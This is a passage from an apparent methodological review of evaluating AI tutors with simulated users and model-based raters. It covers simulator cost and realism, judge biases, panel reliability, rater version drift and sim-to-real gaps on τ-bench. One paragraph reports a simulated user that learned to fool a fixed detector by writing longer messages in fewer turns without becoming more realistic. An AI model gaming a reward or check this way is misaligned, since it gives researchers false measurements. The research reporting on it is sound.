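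Developing a new simulator can cost even more. Dou and colleagues spent about $50,000 on language models, five times what they spent on human data. At the prices they report, running all eleven versions on their roughly 900 conversations would have cost about $1,000. The rest went on other work, including extracting profiles, trying other models as users and raters, and testing the 18 assistants, and probably on experiments they did not publish. A team that reuses their prompts can avoid much of this expense.

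A cheaper check is to ask people whether the simulated users seem real. For *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, five experts rated six candidate models in ten scenarios without knowing which model was which, and the researchers chose Claude Sonnet 5. This is a sensible way to reject bad candidates, but SimulatorArena's writing-style profiles showed that a more convincing simulated student does not necessarily give more accurate results.

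### When to repeat the check

A check applies only to the model and prompt that played the user, the rater, and the kind of task it tested. Changing any of these can change the results. When Dou and colleagues kept the tutoring profile but replaced GPT-4o with each of four other models, the correlation fell from 0.77 to between 0.65 and 0.73. A team may have to switch models anyway, because developers retire old ones.

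Changing the simulated user can even reverse the ranking of assistants. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained several assistants with different simulated users, then tested every assistant with every simulated user. The table gives scores out of 100 for three of the assistants.

| Assistant | Tested with a plainly prompted user | Tested with a user trained on real messages |
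|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| After practice with the plainly prompted user | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| After practice with prompted users of varied personality | 87.6 | 80.3 |

The assistant that had practised with the plainly prompted user came out slightly ahead when tested with that user, but more than seven points behind when tested with the other. The same automated judges scored all the conversations, so the difference came from the simulated users. A team should therefore never test a tutor only with the simulated student it used for training, even if that student once passed a check against people.

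Assistants also change, and Dou and colleagues had human ratings only for older ones. When simulated users wrote documents with 18 old and new assistants, 17 received average interaction ratings between 8.82 and 9.10. Only new human ratings could show whether the new assistants were that similar or the simulated users were too easily pleased to tell them apart.

Whether simulation is cheap depends on how often the team has to repeat the check. If the team runs one 504-conversation comparison a month and a $10,000 check lasts a year, the check adds $1.65 to the cost of each conversation. If the team has to repeat the check every month, it adds almost $20, which is more than a real student would cost.

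### Simulators trained on real messages

Prompts only partly undo an assistant's habit of being thorough and polite. Naous and colleagues instead trained a model on what real users wrote in WildChat, a collection of conversations between the public and ChatGPT. They call the method "flipping the dialogue" because the model learns to predict the user's messages instead of the assistant's replies.

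A conversation with K user messages gives K + 1 training examples, one for each message and one for when the user leaves. About 344,000 conversations produced just over a million examples. GPT-4o wrote a short summary of each user's goal, and the model being trained received this summary along with the conversation so far.

The resulting model, UserLM-8b, predicted what people would write much better than the untrained models did. On conversations from a different collection, its perplexity was 7.4, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens each time, compared with 20.8 for the best untrained model. UserLM-8b's opening messages were also about as varied as those of real users, while GPT-4o's were more repetitive.

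GPT-4o's success rate on maths and coding tasks fell from 74.6% with a prompted user to 57.4% with UserLM-8b. Naous and colleagues see the lower figure as the more realistic estimate, and it may be, but an assistant will also fail if the user leaves out part of the task. When Gul and colleagues later tested UserLM-8b on tasks of their own, it conveyed only 64% of the required information, so some of the 17-point drop could be due to such omissions.

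Gul and colleagues tried to fix this in UserLM-2.0. They first trained a model on real messages, then let it practise conversations and rewarded it according to

reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the model copies its instructions, repeats itself word for word or starts acting as the assistant, and this makes the whole reward 0. Coverage is the share of the task's details that the model conveys, and termination rewards it for ending the conversation at the right time. For naturalness, the model has to fool a detector, a small separate model trained to tell real users from simulated ones.

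The researchers retrained the detector every 25 steps. When they left it unchanged, the simulated user learned within 75 steps to beat it by writing longer messages in fewer turns, without becoming more like a person. Using a language model to judge naturalness also worked badly, which is a reason for caution about the GPT-4o judgments of realism in SimulatorArena.

To compare simulators, Gul and colleagues counted a conversation as valid if it passed the quality test, ended properly, covered at least 80% of the task and got past at least one of three detectors.

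| Who wrote the user's messages | Task details conveyed | Fooled a detector | Valid conversations | Cost per 100 valid conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol with a prompt | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% | $205.20 |
| UserLM-8b | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% | $0.16 |
| Suh and colleagues' trained user | 60.7% | 40.9% | 14.1% | $2.14 |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% | $0.11 |
| Real people | 96.0% | 100.0% | 80.2% | – |

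Most of the difference between $205.20 and 11 cents comes from the price of the models. Each GPT-5.6-Sol conversation cost about 14 cents, while UserLM-2.0 is small enough to produce one for a twentieth of a cent. The rest comes from discarding 14 of every 15 GPT-5.6-Sol conversations, though a team with less strict requirements might keep more. Discarding conversations can also make the comparison between the two tutors unfair, because more of version B's sessions will pass the filter if its questions draw more details out of the simulated student.

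A detector trained specifically on UserLM-2.0's messages can still recognise them easily. It gave them an average 9% chance of being real, compared with 96% for messages from real people. UserLM-2.0 also struggles with complicated tasks. When a task had seven separate details, only 13% of its conversations were valid. Gul and colleagues used a single assistant throughout, so their results don't show how UserLM-2.0 would react to a very good or very bad tutor.

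The best evidence that training simulated users on real messages helps is a study in which Suh and colleagues asked 283 Prolific participants to write something with two assistants at once and choose the better reply at every turn. The assistant trained with a simulated user that had learned from real messages beat the original assistant 58% of the time. The assistant trained with a simulated user that was only prompted won 51% of the time, no better than chance, although its scores in simulation had risen by 20 points. On a separate benchmark, using a larger model for the trained simulated user produced a significantly better assistant, but using a larger model for the prompted one did not.

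This experiment tested simulated users as practice partners, not for choosing between finished assistants, and all its participants were doing writing tasks. It still suggests that a prompted simulated user can reward changes that real people don't care about.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains the simulated user to produce private reactions and a rating after each reply, as well as the next message. These simulated users were more realistic than prompted ones or those trained on messages alone. If the ratings also prove accurate, the same model could play the student and rate the student's satisfaction, so a separate rater would not have to guess it from the transcript.

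For the team with the two tutors, the main obstacle is data. WildChat contains conversations with a general chatbot, so it doesn't show how a 14-year-old reacts to a hint about fractions. Once enough pupils had used the product, the team could train a simulated student on its own logs, though it would have to keep the model from repeating pupils' private details. The computing is affordable. Training UserLM-8b took 227 hours on four graphics processors, or about $900 at an assumed $1 per processor-hour, less than a tenth of the $10,000 for checking the simulated student against real ones.

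## How reliable the model that does the scoring is

The automated rater accounts for only about one cent of the 14-cent cost of a simulated tutoring session, but its scores determine which tutor the team ships. It also has its own biases.

### From a prompt to a score

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, described three ways to use a language model as a judge. The model can score a single answer, compare two answers, or grade an answer against a correct solution. The prompt contains the conversation, the criteria and the required format of the verdict. The model usually writes a short explanation, and a program then extracts the score or the winner.

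The program that reads the scoring model's verdicts can fail to read some of them. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro first wrote its verdicts in free text, and the program could not read about 24% of them, so Ayyagari switched to a form with a fixed field. In one experiment in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), the program counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A. That rule would favour one tutor if answer A always came from that tutor.

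When a model scores a maths tutor, its prompt should include the correct solution. In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgments with the plain prompt, but in only 3 of 20 with a reference solution. Newer models need less help. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models in March and April 2026 on JudgeBench, where one of two answers is objectively better. GPT-4o, from 2024, chose the better answer 67% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 96% of the time.

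### Checking the rater against people

Teams check an automated rater by having people judge a sample of the same conversations and comparing the verdicts. Zheng and colleagues did this with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

On the same benchmark, Norman and colleagues found agreement of 79 to 85%, but kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement, which they give as the reason for the gap, explains only part of it, because with three equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would still give a kappa of 0.78. Much of the gap probably comes from ties, since the percentages leave out pairs that people called a tie and the kappas appear to include them. Models may therefore be poor at recognising when people see no difference, which matters if the two tutors are similar.

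A good result on one benchmark also does little to predict a model's result on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 models on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. The team therefore needs human ratings of its own tutoring sessions.

Human ratings are noisy too, so an automated rater can't be expected to agree with them perfectly. Yang and colleagues compared automated raters with people on two datasets. On the first, the kappa was 0.75 between the best model and people, and 0.92 between people. On the second, the best model's kappa with people was 0.62, higher than the 0.56 between people.

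### Position bias

Position bias is a preference for the first or second answer regardless of quality. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and measured how far each model's rate of choosing the first answer was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8 for GPT-5.4 and 19 for the small model Qwen 3 8B.

A model can judge one kind of material well and another badly. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 4 points in that study, but when *BayesJudge* (2026) used it to compare summaries, its verdicts in the two orders conflicted in 908 cases. In 794 of those, it chose whichever summary came second. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the order reversed 24% of verdicts for the most consistent of four models and 53% for the least consistent.

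The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the model twice, once with the answers in each order, and count a win only if the same assistant wins both times. Any other result is a tie. This stops either assistant from gaining by its position, but it also discards information. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that 55% of verdicts from a panel of older open models reversed when the order changed, compared with the 50% expected from a model choosing at random. Each reversed pair became a tie, including pairs in which one answer was better. If the remaining 45% favoured one assistant by 70 to 30, and each tie counted as half a win for both, the overall result would be 59 to 41, which understates that assistant's lead.

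Scoring each session separately avoids position bias, but the scores may bunch together. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the ten assistants in Ayyagari's study an average of 9.58 out of 10 on MT-Bench, which left little room to distinguish good assistants from very good ones.

### Length and presentation

Length bias is a preference for longer answers that are no better. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with a reworded copy of a list they already contained. Two of the three models tested preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and the third, GPT-4, did so 9% of the time.

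Recent results on length bias depend on the test. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 models. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, gave models pairs of answers with equal content, one of them more elaborately worded. GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborate version every time, although its correlation in Norman and colleagues' study was only 0.01. Ordinary answers differ in many ways besides length, so a low correlation does not show how a model scores two equally good ones. Across 15 models, Xu and colleagues found the bias toward elaborate wording strong in several cheap models and absent in the most capable.

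A common remedy is to estimate the effect of length and subtract it. Xu and colleagues prove that comparisons alone cannot provide that estimate. Suppose an answer's apparent quality is

θ + c · x

where θ is its true quality, x its length and c the weight the rater gives to length. The verdicts reveal only the sum. If version A writes long explanations and wins 60% of the time, it may be the better tutor, or the rater may favour length. Both explanations fit the verdicts equally well, and 26 times as many comparisons did not help to separate them.

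If the team subtracts the effect of length, it is assuming that longer answers are no better on average. That would unfairly penalise version A if its extra sentences helped students. The team can test the assumption with a few human ratings, or show the rater the same explanation at two lengths.

Another remedy is to tell the scoring model to ignore presentation. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested this with answers that differed only in citation-like formatting. GPT-5.5 chose the formatted version 86% of the time on one set of questions. Strict instructions removed the preference, and models still recognised clearly wrong answers at least 93% of the time. But they began to call a tie when one answer was moderately better, which is the kind of difference the team wants to detect. Having a model first rewrite both answers in a plain format and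 then compare them avoided nearly all of this loss but required a second request.

### Preference for related models

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own answers more highly than other raters do. It is easily confused with quality, since a strong model that ranks its own answers first may be right. Awuni and colleagues therefore held the answers fixed and changed the rater. Models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared answers from all four, with each pair presented in both orders. Each family received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own rater than from the other three. The average difference was 6.7 points, while the median gap between neighbours in the top ten of the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard was 1.1 points.

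*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. The rater may be responding to familiar wording. Awuni and colleagues found that models could predict text from their own family more easily, and adjusting for this reduced the measured preference by 61%.

A rater from an unrelated model family avoids this preference, though it may have others. The preference doesn't always change a ranking. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, raters were somewhat lenient towards their own family, but the order of the models stayed much the same. If the team's two tutors run on the same language model, most of the preference should cancel out. It is a serious concern if version A runs on Claude, version B runs on GPT, and the rater is either Claude or GPT.

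### High agreement with the wrong winner

Suppose people and an automated rater compare the same 1,000 pairs of tutoring sessions. Most of the people prefer version B in 530 pairs. The automated rater agrees with the majority on 900 pairs, for a kappa of 0.80, which looks excellent.

Now suppose the rater favours long explanations. Of its 100 errors, 90 are pairs in which it picks version A and people picked B, and only 10 go the other way. Version B's total becomes

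530 − 90 + 10 = 450

so version A wins. Had the errors split evenly, version B would have kept its 530 wins. Collecting 10,000 pairs would make the wrong result look more certain. The human check should therefore show which tutor the rater's errors favour, as well as how often it errs.

People can also favour long explanations, but their preferences vary and partly cancel out across raters, whereas a single model's preference affects every session it scores. Ayyagari tested 15 expected results, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 12 of them in all ten runs, but only 8 held in every run with every rater.

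### Why a panel has fewer votes than members

Automated raters are much more repeatable than people. In the film recommendation study, a single person's satisfaction rating had a reliability of only 0.30. Ayyagari had four models judge the same pairs ten times with the randomness setting at zero. Two runs disagreed on 0.13% to 9.7% of verdicts, depending on the model and benchmark. No assistant's overall result against the reference model changed from a win to a loss.

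But a model can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. The most consistent model was Claude Haiku 4.5, which had so often chosen the second summary in *BayesJudge*. Asking one model several times also adds little, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. Yang and colleagues found correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between the errors in repeated votes.

A panel of different models should do better, but different models also make many of the same mistakes. If k raters have an average correlation of r between their errors, the number of effective votes is

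k / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

The panel is worth one vote per rater when r = 0 and a single vote in total when r = 1. The denominator is the same as in the Spearman–Brown formula, but here r measures shared mistakes rather than agreement about real differences.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and counted an answer as an error if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more models with similarly correlated errors could not raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

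The nine-member panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases. Kohli estimates that panels of people doing the same kind of task provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes.

Other panels show similar losses. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels for online shops. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared panels on pairs of chatbot answers.

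| Panel | Raters | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven model families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Models and prompts for product labels (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

A panel with more effective votes is not always more accurate. The three strong models in the last row made few errors, and their majority was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed panel of 11 strong and weak models had more effective votes, 3.8, but was right 91.5% of the time.

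The low counts matter most when a team calculates statistical significance, because ten scores for one tutoring session are still evidence about only one session. When Hossain and colleagues treated all ten votes from the five small open models as independent, they found a significant winner in up to 28% of comparisons where a test that counted each pair of answers once found none.

### What 32 raters are worth in people

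In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (September 2026), Li, Yu and Li expressed the value of a larger panel of models as a number of human raters. They gave 32 models from ten providers 1,000 items from each of three language tasks. Two tasks asked whether one sentence followed from another, and the third asked which of two explanations was more plausible. Every item already had labels from 100 people.

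The researchers compared the spread of the models' answers with the spread of the human labels. They then calculated how many randomly chosen people's labels would have to be averaged to match the error of the panel of models. On the first task, one person's label has an expected squared error of 0.454, and the average of m labels has an expected squared error of 0.454 / m. The panel's error was 0.197, so it was as accurate as the average of 0.454 / 0.197 = 2.3 people's labels.

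| Task | Effective votes | People needed for equal accuracy | People needed for equally varied errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set (MNLI) | 2.0 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| Sentence pairs, second set (SNLI) | 2.2 | 3.75 | 6.5 |
| Choice of explanation (αNLI) | 2.0 | 3.4 | 6.5 |

The last column is higher because it measures only how much the models' errors differ from one another, not how large they are. The column for equal accuracy is the better guide for a team that wants to know what people think. The researchers project that doubling the panel to 64 models would add the equivalent of at most 0.12 of a person.

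Matching two to four people is respectable, since many studies pay for only one rating per conversation. But adding people would keep reducing the error, while adding similar models soon stops helping. The estimate may also differ for tutoring, because none of these tasks involved a conversation. On another 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity, a panel of 32 models was equivalent to only 1.5 people.

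The choice of models can matter more than their number. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two with less accurate ones that made different mistakes. The best of these panels had more varied errors and were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate than the original panels. The researchers chose and tested the panels on the same items, so the gain on new items may be smaller.

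### When a new version replaces the rater

A team cannot always keep using the same model as a rater. Ayyagari planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the older one became unavailable on the cloud service during the study.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured the effect of replacing a scoring model with a newer version. They had old and new versions of three models score the same machine-learning research proposals with the same instructions. The table excludes the small set of proposals they selected for calibration.

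| Replacement | Change in average score | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 standard deviations higher | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 lower, possibly by chance | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 higher | 59% |

Some of the changes in the top 30% would occur even if the same model scored everything twice. Mistral's new version had a worse problem, as it gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific explanation for each, so someone reading a few of them might not have noticed that the scores were nearly all the same.

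Newer scoring models are not reliably stricter or better. In Ayyagari's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a set of MT-Bench answers an average score of 8.33, and version 4.6 gave the same answers 7.64. Yang and colleagues found no significant improvement in accuracy between successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model, and the latest release still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the answers.

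Suppose the team scores version A in spring and version B in autumn, after the scoring model has had an upgrade like Qwen's. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the new rater adds about two-thirds of a point to version B's score, which is more than the half-point difference the team wants to detect. The safest solution is to have the new model score the old transcripts too, which would cost about $7 for 504 sessions at 1.3 cents each.

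Before switching to a new scoring model, the team can test it on a fixed set of conversations. Zhang and Yang propose collecting about 200 test scores. Under their proposal, the team can adjust the scores if only the average has changed, but has to rescore everything if the order has changed. If the new model gives nearly every conversation the same score, the team should not use it for that task.

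Providers can update the scoring model without announcing it. *Who Drifted* (2026) recommends regularly rescoring a fixed set of items that already have human labels. If the scores for new tutoring sessions fall while those for the fixed set stay the same, the tutor or its students have changed. If the scores for the fixed set change too, the scoring model has changed.

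## How results change when real people replace simulated users

An automated rater can only score the conversations it receives, and simulated users may converse differently from real ones. Researchers can measure this sim-to-real gap by replacing the simulated users with people while keeping the assistant, tasks and scoring the same.

A simulated result can be right or wrong about how well an assistant does (the level), which assistant does better (the ranking), and what goes wrong (the kind of failure). The level might be the share of students who reach the right answer, and the kind of failure helps developers see what to repair. The team can choose between its two tutors if only the ranking carries over to real students, but it needs an accurate level to decide whether either tutor is good enough for a school.

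### τ-bench with 451 people

Much of the evidence comes from τ-bench, a set of 165 customer-service tasks, 115 for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A language model plays the customer and follows written instructions. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no suitable keyboard is available, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. The assistant, called the agent in τ-bench, can look up and change orders but must follow the company's rules.

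When a conversation ends, a program checks the result. The agent passes only if the database is in the one correct final state and the agent gave the customer all the required information. No language model judges the outcome, so if the pass rate changes when people play the customers, the cause is either differences in the conversations or chance.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, hired 451 people on Prolific to play customers. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, producing 495 conversations with an agent running on GPT-5.2. They then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

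The agent passed 63.6% of the tasks with people and 77.8% with the most favourable of 31 customer simulators. The typical gap is smaller, but the agent still passed more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. The human figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 14-point gap with the most favourable simulator.

The four models trained to imitate users or to sound human all produced lower pass rates than people did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions, not to greater realism. UserLM-8b, which Naous and colleagues trained on real messages, sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. A low pass rate is therefore weak evidence that a simulated user is realistic.

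### What the simulated customers did differently

In one task, the customer had to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and a ZIP code, the human participant typed only those two. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, said it did not remember the order number, and later thanked the agent. GPT-4o finished in three turns, while the participant took eight.

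The same differences appear across all the tasks:

| Share of the user's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Had three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contained a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggested a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to volunteer details such as order numbers and rarely blamed the agent when something went wrong. Real people were more likely to write things like "This is ridiculous". Cooperative customers make the agent's work easier, which probably explains much of the gap in pass rates. However, the researchers counted these behaviours with word lists and patterns, which do not show whether a change of approach followed a mistake by the agent.

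The human conversations may also be less messy than real use, because GPT-5 screened them and kept only those in which the participant seemed to have followed the instructions with reasonable effort. In a check of 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that one of the researchers had accepted. If it tended to reject confused or impatient participants, the agent's true success rate with people is lower than 63.6%.

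To compare simulators, Zhou and colleagues built an index from 0 to 100. It is the average of six parts: four for behaviour, one for how closely the agent's success rates match those with people, and one for how closely the simulator's ratings match people's. For each behaviour, the score depends on the simulator's rate M and the human rate H:

100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 48. The best simulator overall, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The three groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another in the same way, so ordinary variation among people explains only a small part of the gap between simulators and people.

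A simulator with a high index can still produce inaccurate success rates. GPT-5.1 had an index of 73.5, but the agent's success rates with it were off by an average of 17.2 points across five groups of tasks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they were off by only 8.1 points, about as much as the groups of people differed from each other, although its index of 60.3 was the fourth-lowest of the 31. Some of that accuracy may be luck, since it is the best of 31 results. A team that only needs a success rate should still check the success-rate part of the index separately, because a simulator can write unlike a customer and yet give the agent a task of about the right difficulty.

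### Ratings and the pass mark

After each conversation, the participants rated the agent. GPT-5.1, a model with about average agreement, answered the same questions about the same conversations. On average, it rated the agent 1.11 steps higher than the participants did on a three-step scale for whether the agent seemed human, and 0.83 steps higher on a five-step scale for willingness to use the agent again. It rated the agent lower than the participants did only on whether the task had succeeded, by 0.15 steps.

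The benchmark's pass/fail check did not match people's judgments either. Participants called the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. A developer can therefore learn almost nothing from the check about whether the user thought the task had succeeded.

Zhou and colleagues reasonably see this as a weakness of the pass mark. A single pass or fail cannot distinguish an agent that completed a request from one that correctly refused a forbidden one, and later audits found errors in some of the tasks. But users can be wrong too. Participants saw some of the agent's steps, but a customer may still be satisfied without noticing that the refund went to the wrong card. Developers should therefore report both the pass rate and users' judgments.

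### Asking the simulator to be more difficult

Zhou and colleagues tried to reduce these differences by describing them in the simulator's instructions. On 50 of the tasks, they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration after errors.

| | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
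| Share of all words in the first two messages | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Messages containing a dash | 1.7% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Average error in success rates | – | 18 points | 29 points |
| Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The new prompt made the simulated customer less polite and slower to give information, but also too uncertain, and the success rates became less accurate. This was one attempt with one model, so a better prompt might work. Even so, a team that adjusts its simulated students until they sound right can make its results less accurate without noticing.

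All 451 participants dealt with the same agent, so the study cannot show whether simulated customers would rank two agents correctly. Detecting a 5-point difference between two agents with success rates around 64% would take about 1,450 conversations between people and each agent, according to the sample-size formula for comparing two averages. Giving both agents the same tasks would reduce that number.

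### The same agent with users in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) also used τ-bench, but only the shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They first changed only the model that played the customer. Over three runs of all 115 tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

Success rates with these two simulators typically varied by 3 to 4 points from run to run, so a 9-point difference is probably real. Its size is less certain, because these were the lowest and highest results among four models. The agent was the same with both simulators. It may have scored higher with Sonnet 4.5 because that model played the customer better or had seen the tasks during training.

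The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, who each completed four tasks from a set of 18. To choose the set, the researchers had run every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and picked three tasks for each number of passes from zero to five, so the average simulated success rate was 50% by design. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, close to the simulated rate.

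The differences were larger within individual difficulty levels. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of American participants on tasks it had never passed with the simulated customer, but with only 39.0% on tasks it had passed three times out of five. The average gap across all six levels was 15.1 points. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users make hard tasks look too hard and moderately difficult ones too easy.

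### How much of the pattern is regression to the mean

Regression to the mean would have produced part of this pattern even with a perfectly realistic simulator, because the same five runs were used both to sort the tasks into levels and to calculate the simulated success rates. If the agent can pass a task 30% of the time, it still has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row, which would put the task in the 0% level. The agent would probably do better on that task in any new set of conversations, with people or with the same simulator. Similarly, the agent passed some tasks five times partly by luck, and it would do worse on those in new conversations.

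The size of the effect depends on how difficult the tasks really are. If their true success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a task with k passes in five runs would have an expected success rate in new runs of

(k + 1) / 7

| Passes in five runs | Reported simulated rate | Expected rate in new runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14% |
| 1 | 20% | 29% |
| 2 | 40% | 43% |
| 3 | 60% | 57% |
| 4 | 80% | 71% |
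| 5 | 100% | 86% |

On this assumption, the average gap between the last two columns is 8.6 points, more than half of the 15.1 that Seshadri and colleagues report for the United States. The effect would be smaller if the agent almost always passed some tasks and almost always failed the rest. The effect accounts for about 14 of the 31 points on the hardest tasks, but only 3 of the 21 points on the tasks with three passes. The remaining gap may be a real difference between people and the simulator, though with three tasks per level, one unusual task could produce much of it.

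The same problem affects a follow-up experiment, in which the simulated customer was told to be less polite. When the 18 tasks were run again, 11 moved to a different level. The researchers took this as a sign that small changes to the prompt matter. But if the true success rates were evenly spread, about 11 tasks would be expected to move even with the same prompt.

Running the chosen tasks another five times would have avoided this problem, with the first set of runs used to sort the tasks and the second to calculate the success rates. This would have required 90 more simulated conversations. Zhou and colleagues largely avoided the problem by sorting tasks by the agent's average success across all their simulators, so a few lucky runs with one simulator had little influence.

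### Differences between groups of users

Regression to the mean cannot explain the differences between groups of participants, because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated results. In the United States, they recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, which has its own grammar and vocabulary. The participants described their own everyday English. The last column gives the average gap between success with people and with simulated customers.

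| Participants | Success rate | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
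| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

Simulated users succeeded 50% of the time on average, which was almost exactly right for real speakers of Standard American English but more than 10 percentage points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap between the two groups remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, where Standard American English speakers succeeded 52.1% of the time and African American Vernacular English speakers 33.4%, although the latter figure comes from only 22 people.

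The study cannot show that dialect caused the difference, because the two groups also differed in race and perhaps in other ways the survey did not cover. The differences between countries were not statistically significant. With about 40 people per country and four tasks each, a country's success rate has a standard error of around 4 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

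Telling the simulator where the customer came from did not reliably help. Giving it a typical Indian name and a home in Mumbai shrank the average gap for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the equivalent prompt for Kenya increased the gap by 8.6 points. These changes depend on re-sorting the tasks after five new runs, so some of them may be noise.

The causes of failure differed as well. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers and decided who had caused each failure. With simulated customers, the agent alone was at fault in 49% of cases and the customer alone in 40%. With people, the figures were 24% and 62%. A developer who read only the simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's mistakes and might overlook the need to help customers who misunderstand it or leave out information.

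### Paid participants and real customers

One could object that both studies compare one imitation with another, since people paid to follow a script are not real customers either. The high share of failures caused by participants makes this a serious objection. Someone exchanging their own keyboard is unlikely to forget which switches they prefer, but a participant can easily misread the instructions. Participants may also write short messages because they want to finish quickly. Both would make the agent's success rate lower than it would be with real customers. But a customer who has really lost money may be angrier and less patient than someone pretending, which would make the measured rate too high.

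*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) avoided role-play by using 1,000 conversations that people had held with chatbots for their own purposes, on topics ranging from health questions to job applications. A language model summarised what each person wanted, and simulated users then pursued the same goals with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. The researchers also labelled the feedback in every message, such as praise, complaints and requests to try again. In the last column, 0 means that a simulator gave each kind of feedback as often as real users did, and larger numbers mean a bigger difference.

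| User | Words written per conversation | Distance from real feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 150 | – |
| UserLM-8b | 90 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 3 | 309 | 27.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 418 | 45.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 659 | 27.5 |

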